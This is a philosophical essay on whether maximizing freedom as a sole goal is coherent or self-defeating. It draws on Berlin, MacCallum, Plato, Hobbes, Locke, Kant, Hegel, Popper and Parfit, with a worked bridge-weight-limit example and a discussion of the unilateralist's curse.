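# Is maximizing freedom alone a coherent goal?

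## What does it mean to maximize freedom, and what is the argument against it?

Political philosophers disagree about what freedom means and how much it should count against security, equality or welfare, but most treat it as one good among several. A more radical position is that freedom should be the only goal, so we should always choose the action that leaves the most freedom. A common suspicion is that this goal defeats itself, because freedom seems to need things such as roads, laws and working bodies, which last only under restrictions, and unlimited freedom would include the freedom to break those restrictions. The question now concerns AI as well as politics, since the essay *Freedom Is All We Need* proposes freedom as the only objective to give a superintelligent system.

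### Negative freedom, positive freedom and non-domination

Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, distinguished negative from positive freedom. Negative freedom is the absence of interference by others with what a person might do. The wider the area in which nobody interferes, the freer the person. Berlin did not count incapacity alone as a lack of freedom. A man who cannot jump more than ten feet into the air is not unfree, because no other person is stopping him. Defenders of negative freedom define it by what a person might do rather than what that person wants to do, because otherwise slaves could become free by giving up every wish that their masters would frustrate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains.

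Positive freedom is being one's own master. The encyclopedia's example is a driver trying to reach a tobacco shop before it closes. No roadblocks stop her and nobody forces her to take any turn, so she has negative freedom. But she is not in control of what she does, because she is driven by an addiction she would rather be rid of. The detour will probably make her miss a train she cares about catching. Berlin accepted that people want self-mastery, but he worried that politicians could claim to know a person's "real" self, coerce the actual person, and call the result liberation.

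A third conception of freedom, which its supporters call republican, is non-domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes the definition by Philip Pettit, the leading philosopher of this school: one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. A slave whose kindly master never interferes with him is therefore still unfree, because the master could interfere. Pettit does not count all interference as a loss of freedom; an alcoholic may be grateful to the friend who locks the drinks cupboard. Defenders of negative freedom reply that the slave, however mild his master, runs a higher risk of interference than other people do, and that this risk already makes him less free in the negative sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open. It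 matters for maximizing freedom because a benevolent despot might greatly reduce interference while dominating everybody.

### An agent, an obstacle and an action

The legal philosopher Gerald MacCallum thought that talk of different kinds of freedom was a mistake. In *Negative and Positive Freedom*, MacCallum (1967) argued that every claim about an agent's freedom has the form "x is free from y to do z," where x is the agent, y is an obstacle (a constraint, restriction, interference or barrier), and z is something the agent might do or become. If a speaker leaves out one of the three, the context supplies it. Even "free beer" fits this form, because it means that people are free from the ordinary restrictions of the market to drink the beer without paying. Both views of the driver fit it too. People who call her free mean that nothing outside her stops her, as a whole person, from doing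 anything she might want to do. People who call her unfree mean that her addiction stops her reflective self from catching the train.

Skinner, in *A Third Concept of Liberty*, credits this article with much of the popularity of the belief that a single formula covers all intelligible talk of freedom. Berlin did not accept that belief. According to the Open University, he replied that some important cases of freedom do not fit the three-part pattern. The formula is still useful as a checklist. As it stands, a demand to "maximize freedom" does not specify whose freedom is meant, what they should be free from, or what they should be free to do.

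Theorists disagree most about which obstacles make a person unfree. In *On Freedom and Constraints*, Brookes (2025) describes three cases in which a woman can't enter a building. In the first, a man jumps in front of her. In the second, he has locked the door on his way out, not knowing that she wanted to come in. In the third, a gust of wind slams the door and breaks it. All the theorists agree that the first woman is unfree to enter. Most supporters of negative freedom say the same of the second, except those who require the obstacle to be intentional, and almost all of them say that the third is merely unable to enter. Brookes thinks inability should count as unfreedom whatever its cause. The choice affects how much freedom there is to maximize, because only on this broader view does a door that withstands the wind add to people's freedom.

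MacCallum also warned against asking whether people are free *simpliciter*, that is, free without qualification. Strictly, such a person would face no interference from which he was not free, and there would be nothing he was not free to do or become. By that standard it is idle to ask whether people in society are ever free, since coercion and the threat of it are always present there. His own example of the alternative is a man called Smith, who walks everywhere in a tiny town where cars have right of way. The town introduces crosswalks. Pedestrians must now cross only at these, but while they are on one the cars must give way. Smith can no longer legally cross where he pleases, and at the crosswalk he no longer has to defer to traffic. A restraint on one action has freed him from a different restraint on another action. MacCallum found nothing paradoxical in this unless one insists that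 Smith must be either free or unfree, full stop. (That law in general creates freedom is an older and much larger claim.)

### Acting freely, permitting everything and producing the most freedom

Someone who makes freedom the only goal could be aiming at any of three things, which people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. To describe what is at stake, it helps to define an agent's option set as the actions open to that agent at a given time.

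One possible aim is to perform free acts. The philosopher Charles Taylor drew a related distinction between freedom as opportunity, meaning the possibilities open to a person, and freedom as exercise, meaning doing certain things in certain ways. Performing free acts uses a person's options and need not add to them. A woman who spends her savings on a painting, without pressure from anyone, acts freely but has fewer options afterward.

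Another possible aim is unlimited permission, meaning that nobody forbids or prevents any act. This definition doesn't specify how many options people will have as a result. The town could give Smith more permission by abolishing the crosswalk rule. He would then be allowed to step into the road anywhere, but he would again have to wait for the cars.

Maximizing freedom means choosing whatever brings about the most freedom for a stated group over a stated time. A maximizer might forbid a good deal. If the crosswalk rule lets the people of the town get about more freely over the years, a maximizer keeps it, however much it restricts Smith on a quiet afternoon. *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 2* contrasts freedom as a limit on how others may treat a person with freedom as an aggregate to increase, and objects that someone who aims only at the aggregate will sacrifice one person's freedom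 whenever doing so raises the total. If this objection is right, the goal is unjust, but it could still be possible to pursue.

"The most freedom" doesn't identify a particular outcome until someone specifies whose freedom counts and over what period. Demolishing a street to build a motorway may leave commuters with more options and the former residents with fewer. A student who spends five years in a strict medical school has fewer options during those years and probably more in the thirty that follow.

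### A bridge with a weight limit

In this argument, a structure is an organised whole, such as a body, a practice or a legal order, that makes certain actions possible. A constraint is anything that rules out states or actions that would otherwise be possible. A necessary constraint is one that a given structure needs to keep existing or working.

Suppose a road bridge is the only way across a river for many miles, and it can bear vehicles of up to 20 tonnes. The council forbids anything heavier and takes away the licence of any driver who ignores the limit. The bridge is a structure that lets people on either bank take a job, visit a hospital or sell vegetables on the other side. The weight limit is a constraint, since it rules out crossing in a 30-tonne lorry. It is a necessary one, because lorries of that weight would make the deck crack and collapse, and then nobody could cross. The council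 also bans fishing from the parapet. That is a constraint too, but it isn't needed to keep the bridge standing, because fishing wouldn't damage it.

The word "constraint" has to be wider here than MacCallum's "obstacle" often is, because it includes physical limits. The strength of the bridge's steel rules out some loads, just as a council could. On Berlin's account, neither the steel nor the river restricts anyone's freedom, because no person is interfering. Strictly, a follower of Berlin should say that the bridge gives people a new ability to cross, while those who identify freedom with ability will say that it makes people freer. Both can agree that it adds to people's option sets.

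Theorists also dispute whether the council's rule makes the lorry driver unfree to cross. On the strictest negative view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with the political philosopher Hillel Steiner, only physical impossibility makes a person unfree to do something. The driver can ignore the sign, so he remains free to cross. Ian Carter, another theorist of negative freedom, replies to those who find this odd that the penalty still reduces the driver's overall freedom, meaning how free he is in total rather than how free he is to do one particular thing. The penalty does this by preventing certain combinations of acts. If the council really does stop him driving, he cannot both take the lorry over today and be on the road next week.

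### The argument in numbered steps

The following argument against maximizing freedom alone is a reconstruction from old ideas. It has no known first author in this compact form.

1. Freedom depends on structures.
2. Every structure has necessary constraints.
3. An agent with unbounded freedom may break any constraint.
4. When an agent breaks a necessary constraint, the structure that depends on it collapses, and the freedom that depended on the structure goes with it.
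5. Therefore unbounded freedom defeats itself.

Premise 1 generalizes from cases like the bridge. Walking requires a working body, making a promise requires a shared practice of promising, and owning a house requires a legal system that recognizes owners. Premise 2 rests on the idea that being organized excludes something, because if every arrangement of the parts were as good as any other, there would be no structure. A body keeps its temperature within a few degrees, for example, and a game of chess continues only while the players move the pieces in certain ways.

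Premise 3 explains what "unbounded" means. An agent's freedom has a bound if there is any constraint it cannot break or is not allowed to break. This is close to MacCallum's idea of being free *simpliciter*, which means being free to do anything. If the driver of the 30-tonne lorry has unbounded freedom, he may drive it onto the bridge. Premise 4 describes what happens when he does. The deck collapses, and nobody, including him, can use the bridge any more.

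The conclusion can mean three things, because "unbounded freedom" can refer to any of the three aims that people conflate in ordinary speech. The first is that an agent who does whatever it likes will destroy the conditions of its own future action. The second is that a world in which nobody forbids or prevents anything will not keep its structures for long. The third, and the only one directly about a goal, is that an agent who tries to maximize freedom will end up producing less of it than it could have.

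### Two ways for a goal to be incoherent

A coherent goal is well defined and not self-defeating. A goal is well defined if it ranks outcomes clearly enough to guide a choice between them. It is self-defeating if agents who successfully act on it achieve it less well than they otherwise would.

Neither fault implies the other. If every captain in a fishing fleet aims for the largest catch over a lifetime, the goal is well defined, because tonnes of fish are easy to count. But if each captain takes more than he otherwise would, the stock may collapse and leave all of them with less. The goal of planting the most beautiful garden in the county may be poorly defined, because there may be no fact about which of two fine gardens is more beautiful. Yet people who try for beauty don't usually end up with uglier gardens than people who don't care.

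According to the numbered argument, pursuing freedom is self-defeating. Whether "the most freedom" is well defined is a separate question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a demand to maximize freedom makes literal sense only if overall freedom comes in degrees that could in principle be measured, and philosophers disagree about how to count or weigh options. The problem of measurement matters little to some of them. Ronald Dworkin and, in his later work, John Rawls treated "the greatest freedom" as shorthand for an adequate list of particular liberties, chosen for the sake of other values. Someone whose only goal is freedom cannot do this, because they have no other values by which to choose the liberties.

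The argument that maximizing freedom is self-defeating also needs some way to measure freedom. After the bridge falls, the lorry driver and his neighbours have plainly lost options and gained none worth mentioning, so they are clearly less free even without a precise scale. But most choices would remove some options and add others, and we cannot say that pursuing freedom has reduced it in those cases unless we can compare the options lost with those gained.

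## Who has argued that unlimited freedom destroys itself?

In the fourth century BC, Plato argued in *The Republic* that too much liberty turns into slavery. Later philosophers reached similar conclusions through different arguments. They disagree about what collapses when freedom has no limits, who causes the collapse, and whether it is certain or only likely.

### From too much liberty to a tyrant

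Plato thought that oligarchy and democracy each fall through an excess of the good they value most. An oligarchy, or rule by the rich, falls because its rulers pursue wealth and neglect everything else, and a democracy falls because its citizens do the same with liberty. This is the old version of the argument closest to the question of freedom as the only goal, because Plato blames the neglect of other things as well as the greed for liberty.

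The citizens first lose respect for authority. They accuse any official who restrains them of being an oligarch, and they insult people who obey as willing slaves. Fathers become afraid of their sons, and teachers flatter their pupils. Plato jokes that even the donkeys barge into anyone who doesn't step aside. Eventually the citizens can't bear any hint of servitude and ignore all laws, written and unwritten.

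The second stage of Plato's account explains how a city without authority becomes a tyranny. The main role belongs to a class of idle spendthrifts, whom he called drones. Their leaders dominate the assembly, take money from the rich, give some of it to the poor and keep most of it. When the rich defend themselves, the leaders accuse them of plotting against the people, which drives them to become real oligarchs. After a round of impeachments and lawsuits, the people choose a champion. He kills opponents through false charges, hints that he will cancel debts and divide up the land, and then asks for a bodyguard because he has made enemies. The people agree because they fear for his safety but not their own. Once in power, he keeps starting wars so that the people will need a leader, and gets rid of anyone brave or wise enough to oppose him.

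Plato described slavery as the likely result of too much freedom, not a certain one. In Paul Shorey's translation it is the "probable outcome", and in Benjamin Jowett's the excess of liberty only "seems" to pass into an excess of slavery. Plato's reason was that an excess tends to bring a reaction in the opposite direction, in the seasons, in plants, in animal bodies and above all in politics. He was firmer about some of the steps. He thought that once the champion has shed the blood of fellow citizens, inevitably either his enemies will kill him or he will become a tyrant.

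There is little historical evidence for the generalization. Shorey's notes to Plato mention that Aristotle thought the trick with the bodyguard belonged to the past, and that the historian George Grote found no case in Greek history of radical measures such as cancelling debts and dividing land. Plato's symptoms of excessive freedom also include slaves who are as free as the people who bought them, and equal rights between men and women. Someone trying to maximize freedom would count both as large gains, which makes the argument awkward to borrow.

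### Danger from other people

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asked how people would live without a common power to keep them in check. He assumed that they are roughly equal, in that even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or by joining forces with others. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want something that only one can have, they become enemies, and everyone has reason to distrust everyone else.

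Hobbes argued that the most reasonable protection against a neighbour who may attack is to overpower him first. Even people who would gladly live within modest bounds therefore have to subdue others to survive. He added a third cause of quarrel, the desire for reputation, which makes men fight over a smile. The result is a war of every man against every man. Hobbes used "war" to mean a period in which everyone knows that the others are ready to fight, even if they are not fighting all the time, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days.

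In Hobbes's state of nature, every man has a right to every thing, "even to one another's body." Such a right is worth very little. A farmer may take any field, but his neighbours may take the crop, so he has little reason to plant. Hobbes thought that people without security would also go without shipping, large buildings, arts and learning. His account supports the premise that freedom depends on structures by describing what people can't do without them.

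Strictly, Hobbes did not say that people in this condition lack liberty. He defined liberty as the absence of external impediments, and he called the right of nature a liberty. But his remedy amounts to trading one liberty for another, much as Smith does at MacCallum's crosswalk. Each person should give up the right to all things and keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. He should do this only if others do too, because anyone who did it alone would leave himself open to attack. A man who gives up his right to a field only gets out of his neighbour's way. He doesn't give the neighbour a new right, because the neighbour already had a right to everything. When everyone gives up this right, each person has fewer permissions and meets fewer obstacles.

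Hobbes was more confident than Plato. As long as the right to every thing lasts, he wrote, nobody can be secure, however strong or wise. He admitted that he was inferring this from human passions, and he supported it with everyday evidence. People lock their doors at night, and their chests even inside their own houses, although they know that laws and armed officers protect them. He made an exception for kings, who have no common power above them and watch each other like gladiators with their weapons pointing. Their subjects can still work, so the liberty of kings does not bring the misery that the liberty of individuals does. On this account, unlimited liberty ruins agents who are easy to kill and cannot protect what they make, but it need not ruin every kind of agent.

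Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), described a similar danger and concluded that where there is no law, there is no freedom. He understood liberty as freedom from restraint and violence by others, and he asked who could be free when every other man's whim "might domineer over him." The word "might" brings his conception of freedom close to Pettit's non-domination. This conception also makes his argument partly a matter of definition. If freedom means protection from the arbitrary will of others, a person without law is unfree as long as only law can provide that protection. Whether only law can provide it is a question of fact.

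Locke used "law" to mean more than statutes. He thought Adam lived under a law of reason, so a world without law would be more extreme than one without governments. He didn't think every rule adds to freedom. He thought a hedge that keeps people out of bogs and off precipices hardly deserves to be called confinement, but a law people would be happier without is useless and would "of itself vanish." That prediction is optimistic, since a useless rule such as the ban on fishing from the bridge can easily outlive any reason for it.

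Locke argued that freedom can harm children even when no one else threatens them, because they don't yet have the reason to guide themselves. Parents who turn a child loose too early abandon him to a condition as wretched as that of the animals rather than making him free. They must therefore choose for him, but only until he is old enough to understand the law he lives under.

Karl Popper gave this idea its best-known name, the "paradox of freedom", in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). The paradox is that the absence of any restraint must lead to very great restraint, because it leaves the bully free to enslave the meek. Hobbes had imagined equals who ruin one another, but in Popper's case the weak lose their freedom while the strong may end up with more than they started with. When the weak are enslaved, most people would have little doubt that their loss outweighs the bully's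 gain.

Popper found a form of this paradox in Plato, but he rejected Plato's conclusion that philosopher-kings should rule. He saw no such kings available, and he wanted liberal democratic institutions that limit everyone's freedom to protect it. He doubted that any neat formula could set those limits.

Popper also distinguished the paradox of freedom from two related ones. In the paradox of democracy, a majority votes for a tyrant, so people lose their freedom through an accepted procedure rather than private force. In the paradox of tolerance, a society that tolerates even the intolerant without limit allows them to destroy it. Plato's story of the champion and his bodyguard resembles the paradox of democracy more than the paradox of freedom, since the people themselves grant the champion his power. Popper wrote that unlimited freedom must lead to the strong enslaving the weak, but the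 absence of restraint only makes this possible. His argument also needs the very plausible assumption that some of the strong will do it.

### One person's freedom and everyone else's

The arguments about war and bullying depend on how people are likely to behave, but Kant, in *The Science of Right* (1797), started from a conflict that can arise even among people who wish each other well. Suppose two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, each with unlimited permission to cross immediately. Neither is malicious, but they can't both do what they have permission to do, because their actions are not compossible (possible together).

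According to Kant, an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, meaning one that holds for everyone alike. A rule that whoever reaches a crossing first goes first would meet this condition. The test applies only to outward actions, not to wishes or purposes. If someone buys goods for his business, for instance, whether he makes a profit doesn't affect whether the purchase is right.

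Laws need force behind them, and force itself hinders freedom. Kant answered that whatever resists an obstacle to an effect helps bring that effect about. A wrong is an obstacle to freedom under universal laws, so force that resists a wrong hinders a hindrance to freedom and is consistent with freedom under those laws. If a driver parks across a lane all day, the officers who tow his car interfere with him, but they do so to stop him from blocking everyone else. Kant concluded, by the principle of contradiction, that every right comes with the authority to compel anyone who violates it. His own example is a creditor, whose right to repayment allows him to go beyond appealing to the debtor's conscience and use outside compulsion to make him pay.

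According to this argument, people cannot all have a right to unlimited freedom at the same time, even if nobody acts on that right. Kant claimed logical certainty for the link between rights and compulsion, but not for his starting point, that each person's freedom extends only as far as it can coexist with everyone else's. He called this a postulate, incapable of further proof. The bully could reject it without contradicting himself, unless he also claimed that his freedom was a right that other people share.

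Showing which freedoms are compatible is also different from showing which arrangement contains the most freedom. Kant combines the two ideas in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he calls for a constitution "providing for the greatest human freedom" under laws that let each person's freedom coexist with that of others (quoted in Guyer, *The Moral Foundation of Right*). This is a goal of maximizing freedom, but it includes that limit, so it can't justify unlimited permission.

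### A will that accepts no institution

In *The Phenomenology of Mind*, Hegel (1807) described what he called absolute freedom, with the French Revolution in mind. It was closer to positive freedom on the scale of a whole people than to permission for individuals to do as they please. Under absolute freedom, each citizen sees society as the work of a universal will and sees that will as his own, so he refuses any arrangement that gives him only a part in it.

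Hegel argued that a citizen who insists on unlimited freedom can't accept any way of organizing society. Such a citizen rejects social ranks because each confines its members to one way of life, and separate legislative, judicial and executive powers because anyone working in one of them does only part of the whole task. He can't let a representative act for him, because then he isn't acting himself. Even a single decision is unacceptable, since a particular person has to make it and everyone else has at most a small share in it. People who think this way can't build anything or carry out any positive act together, so they can only destroy. Once they have destroyed the institutions, only the individual is left to destroy. Hegel described the deaths that follow as having no more meaning than cutting through a cabbage.

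Hegel argued that somebody still has to govern, but any government consists of particular people with a particular policy. To everyone else it is only the faction that happened to win, so they have a reason to overthrow it. Its opponents' offence lies in what they intend, not in anything the government can show they have done, so the government comes to treat suspicion as guilt. Hegel thought that people who have felt the fear of death then go back to accepting limited tasks in separate institutions.

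Hegel relied more than any of the others on the premise that every structure has necessary constraints. A court can have a judge only if other people let her judge. A citizen who treats every such limit as a loss of freedom must therefore oppose all courts, even fair ones. Hegel wrote that the overthrow of each government was a necessity, but this holds only if the citizens' demand is that extreme. The argument does not apply to a revolutionary who is content to elect a deputy. It also does not fully explain the Terror of 1793–94, because it leaves out the foreign and civil wars that France was fighting at the time.

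| Philosopher | What collapses | Who causes it | Certain or likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | Authority and law, and then the citizens' freedom | Citizens who resent all rule, demagogues and a popular champion | Likely |
| Hobbes | Security, and the work that depends on it | Everyone, including people who only want to be safe | Certain, given rough equality and ordinary human passions |
| Locke | Freedom, understood as protection from the arbitrary will of others | Anyone able to interfere, even if he never does | Certain by definition, if only law can protect people |
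| Kant | The idea of unlimited freedom as a right for all | Nobody | Logically certain, given a postulate he did not try to prove |
| Hegel | Institutions, and then individual lives | Citizens and governments acting in the name of a universal will | Necessary, if citizens refuse every partial role |
| Popper | The freedom of the weak | The strong | Worded as certain, but dependent on how the strong behave |

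## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

The numbered argument's conclusion, that unbounded freedom defeats itself, doesn't follow from its premises. They imply that an agent is free to break a necessary constraint and describe what happens if it does, but they don't imply that any agent ever will. All four premises could be true in a town where everyone is free to drive a 30-tonne lorry over the bridge, nobody wants to, and the bridge stands for centuries. The argument therefore needs extra premises, and whether plausible ones exist depends on what "unbounded freedom" means.

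### From "can" to "will"

An old principle about possibility would close the gap. Hintikka argues in *Aristotelian Infinity* that Aristotle accepted some form of what the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy called the principle of plenitude. In one form, the principle is that, given infinite time, every genuine possibility must eventually be realized. If that is true, and drivers remain free to overload the bridge forever, one of them eventually will.

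The principle is hard to believe, and it wouldn't help much even if it were true. An event that is certain only in infinite time may happen long after the deck has rusted through. The principle also applies to useful acts. If drivers are free to strengthen the bridge as well as overload it, somebody would eventually strengthen it too, perhaps before anyone overloads it.

A more modest premise, that there is always some chance of a breach, would not be enough to show that a breach is eventually certain. Suppose a single driver has a 0.1% chance each year of overloading the bridge. If that chance stays the same, the bridge's chance of surviving n years is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 99% after ten years and 37% after a thousand, and falls toward zero as n grows. But if he becomes more careful and the chance halves every year, the yearly chances add up to only 0.2%, so the bridge is more than 99.8%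 likely to survive however long he lives.

People also don't choose at random. A woman who slices bread at breakfast every morning for fifty years has the means to stab her husband each time. He survives because she has no reason to stab him and excellent reasons not to. Whether an agent will break a necessary constraint depends mostly on its reasons, which depend on its aim.

### A maximizer at the bridge

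Unlimited permission doesn't determine what people will want to do, but someone trying to maximize freedom has a reason to protect the things future freedom depends on.

Suppose only one driver uses the bridge, and he cares only about how many ways he has of crossing the river. If he respects the weight limit, he has four every year. He can walk, drive a car or drive a light lorry over this bridge, or he can use the next one. If he ignores the limit, he can also take a 30-tonne or a 40-tonne lorry over, which makes six. But the deck then collapses at the end of the year, and afterward he can cross only by the next bridge.

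His best choice depends on how much he cares about later years. Let g be the weight he gives to next year relative to this year, so that the year after next has weight g², and so on. Keeping the limit is worth 4 + 4g + 4g² + … = 4/(1 − g), and breaking it is worth 6 + g + g² + … = 6 + g/(1 − g).

| Weight on next year (g) | Value of keeping the limit | Value of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 15 |
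| 0.4 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.25 |

If he breaks the limit, he gains two ways of crossing this year and loses three in every later year. The loss outweighs the gain whenever g is above 0.4. A driver below that threshold is extremely impatient, since he would give up ten options next year to have four now. The threshold would rise to about 0.87 if overloading added twenty ways of crossing this year instead of two. But for someone who cares about later years almost as much as this one, a permanent loss outweighs any gain that lasts only a year.

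Even a patient maximizer will sometimes break the bridge. If a flood is certain to carry it away next month, he loses almost nothing by sending the heavy lorries over first. A driver who counts only his own freedom and is emigrating at New Year can also overload it without losing any options himself. Neither defeats his own goal, because each ends up with more of the freedom he counts than if he had kept to the weight limit. The emigrant's neighbours lose options, but that is an objection to whose freedom he counts.

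The calculation also undercounts the careful driver's options. It gives him four ways of crossing, which would be right if a steel barrier stopped the heavy lorries. If he keeps to the limit by choice, he can still take a heavy lorry over at any time, so he has six options this year and six next year, provided that he never uses the two that involve a heavy lorry. Sending one over adds no option, because he could already do it. On a strict count of options, even the driver with g at 0.2 does better by leaving the bridge alone, with a total of 7.5 against 6.25. He is tempted to break it only if he values using his options as well as having them.

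This driver is a counterexample to the argument. He is able and allowed to break any constraint, so his freedom is unbounded in the sense of premise 3, and the bridge is still standing. His decision to be careful doesn't bound his freedom, because a constraint, as the argument uses the word, rules out something that would otherwise be possible, and he could change his mind tomorrow. He can't both overload the bridge this year and drive over it next year, but that is because of the strength of the steel, whatever he decides.

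### A thousand drivers

The argument regains much of its force when many people can break the same constraint. Suppose 1,000 drivers use the bridge and each independently has a 0.1% chance of overloading it in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With ten drivers, it is about 99%. Over ten years, the chance that the bridge survives is about 90% with ten drivers and about 1 in 22,000 with 1,000.

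In a typical year at least 997 of the thousand drivers do nothing wrong, but the bridge survives only if all of them behave. Each driver would have to become a hundred times more careful to bring the bridge's yearly chance of survival back up to 99%. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gave a similar warning about engineers who ignore one-in-a-million risks. If each of the many components in many nuclear reactors has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any day, it won't take many days to run the risk a million times.

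The figures assume that the drivers act independently. If they tend to be reckless in the same years, the bridge will more often go a year untouched. The example still shows that, given enough chances, what can happen very probably will, without any principle of plenitude. It also supports the assumption Popper needed, that some of the strong will try to enslave the weak, because in a large population it is very unlikely that nobody would try.

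Unlimited permission fails in this town, but a maximizer would not choose it. Someone who could set the rules and wanted the townspeople to have the most freedom over the years would make the same calculation and put up a barrier. The barrier would take two ways of crossing away from each driver and protect three others.

### Which versions of the goal defeat themselves

Parfit distinguished several ways a theory about what to do can be self-defeating. As the philosopher Adams (1989) summarizes them, self-defeat is direct if it results from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it results from trying to follow the theory or from having a desire or disposition to do so. It is individual if one person's adherence frustrates that person's aims, and collective if everyone's adherence frustrates everyone's aims. The numbered argument is a charge of direct self-defeat, because it concerns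 people who successfully act on their goal.

A person who aims at the most freedom for herself over her whole life can't directly defeat her own aim. Parfit proved this for self-interest, and his proof also applies to freedom. If her choices leave her as free as she could have been, then each choice was the best one open to her, so she was following the goal all along. It therefore can't be certain that she would have been freer if she had ignored it.

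Someone who wants only the most freedom can defeat his own aim indirectly. Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver would take him home for a large reward, which the man could pay only on arrival. But the man can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so the driver doesn't believe his promise and leaves him in the desert. The same would happen to a man who never gives up an option, since paying the reward would leave him with less money and fewer things he could do. Parfit denied that such cases make a theory fail in its own terms, because anyone who follows the theory should acquire a better disposition. Someone who wants the most freedom should, if he can, become the kind of person who keeps promises even when that leaves him with fewer options.

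According to Parfit, a goal that everyone shares, such as the most freedom for the whole group, can't be directly self-defeating either. If the group's acts together produce the best outcome, nobody could have improved it by acting differently, so everybody has followed the goal successfully. But he found a lesser fault in such a goal, that it may not settle what to do. Suppose two towns on opposite banks of a river can either repair their old bridge or build a better one downstream, and either project needs both towns. If both repair the old one, neither can do any good by switching alone, so each is doing its best given what the other does. Yet both would be freer with the new bridge. As a partial remedy, Parfit proposed that each person should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better together, and persuade the others if he can.

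Direct self-defeat becomes possible when each person aims to maximize his own freedom. Suppose that slightly overweight lorries wear out the bridge's deck without bringing it down, and that each driver who runs one adds an hour a year to the repairs, during which nobody can cross. Running one gives him ten extra days a year on which he can take work across the river, and he loses only an hour by it, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 drivers do this, repairs close the bridge for 1,000 hours a year, or nearly 42 days, and each driver ends up about 32 days a year worse off. Each has done the best he could for his own freedom, but all of them are less free than if none had run an overweight lorry.

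This is a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each do better by confessing, but both do worse if both confess than if neither does. Parfit thought such cases rare between two people, since what one does now usually affects how the other treats him later. They are very common in large groups, where one person's choice has little influence on most of the others. Ten drivers who all know one another might restrain each other in a way that a thousand strangers probably won't.

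Parfit didn't think that these dilemmas refute self-interest as a theory about what it is rational for one person to do, because each person who follows it does succeed, given what the others do. But he argued that if people were choosing a code to encourage publicly and teach in schools, self-interest would give them reason to vote against a self-interested one. A lone driver can defend pursuing his own freedom in the same way. Someone who proposes "maximize your own freedom" as a whole society's only rule can't, because that is a collective code. Each driver would have good reason to vote for an enforced weight limit, but would still have reason to evade it when unlikely to be caught.

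A short-sighted person can face a similar conflict with his later self. Suppose that every year a driver with g at 0.2 can gain two options by skipping some maintenance, at the cost of three options the following year. Next year's loss counts for only 0.6 today, so he skips the maintenance every time. From the second year on, he has one option fewer each year than if he had always done the work. Parfit called such cases intertemporal dilemmas. His own example was that he never wasted energy on being tidy and therefore achieved less at each later time. He thought that a theory concerned only with a person's present aims doesn't fail by its own standard here, because that standard isn't success over time. But the driver can't claim to be getting the most freedom over his life.

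Unlimited permission is different again, because people can value it for its own sake. Someone who does needn't mind if the bridge falls, since the river, rather than another person, then stops people from crossing. Popper's bully is a much better objection. Unlimited permission destroys itself when people use it to restrain each other, and a man who enslaves his neighbours prevents them from doing a great many things.

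### A weight limit that nobody knows

Now suppose the sign showing how much the bridge can bear is missing, and the far-sighted driver with g at 0.9 thinks there is a 30% chance that a heavy lorry will bring the deck down. If he stays with the light vehicles, he can use four ways of crossing every year, worth 40. If he sends the heavy lorries over and the bridge holds, he can use six every year, worth 60, but if it collapses he gets 15. The gamble is worth 46.5 on average, so he reasonably takes it, and three times in ten he destroys the bridge. He should gamble whenever he puts the chance of collapse below about 44%.

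He can do better by asking an engineer first. If the engineer could tell him for certain whether the deck would hold, he would overload it only when that was safe, and his prospects would rise to 54. A maximizer therefore has a reason to find out which constraints are necessary before testing any, although this is often difficult.

Misjudged risks are worse for the maximizer than risks he has judged correctly. If he thinks the chance of collapse is 10% when it is really 90%, he expects 55.5 from the gamble, but its true expected value is 19.5. When people make themselves worse off by pursuing their own interests badly, Parfit called this "a fault, not in S, but in me", where S is the theory of self-interest. The same reply defends the goal of maximizing freedom against the charge that it is directly self-defeating. It is less reassuring as practical advice, because a far-sighted maximizer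 who tests many constraints is like the town with many drivers. If he takes a 5% risk with each of twenty structures, the chance that all of them survive is only about 36%.

Good intentions don't help much when many people can act alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the value of an initiative, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The formula is the same as for the thousand drivers, but p is now the probability of an honest error instead of recklessness. When the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates, p is about 16%, and with four people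 the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. One of the paper's real cases is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits before him but had not. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They can do this without talking to each other if each asks what the initiative would be worth if his own estimate were the highest in the group, because that is when his decision makes the difference. In one of their examples, each of four people should hold back until the estimated benefit is as large as the typical error. People who want the most freedom for everyone could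 adopt this principle and keep their goal, but it is less clear whether they should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support the principle.

Experiments suggest that people also find it harder to cooperate when they don't know where a limit is. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews games in which players pay into a common effort to avoid crossing a threshold, which would cost them all dearly. Groups that know the threshold can coordinate to avoid crossing it. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and catastrophe is almost guaranteed, although players still cooperate more than they do with no threshold at all. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports similar findings for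 shared resources, which people overuse when they don't know the breaking point. Studies disagree about whether it helps to tell players how likely each possible threshold is. These players were looking after their own money, so they are more like drivers who each want their own freedom than like people with a shared goal.

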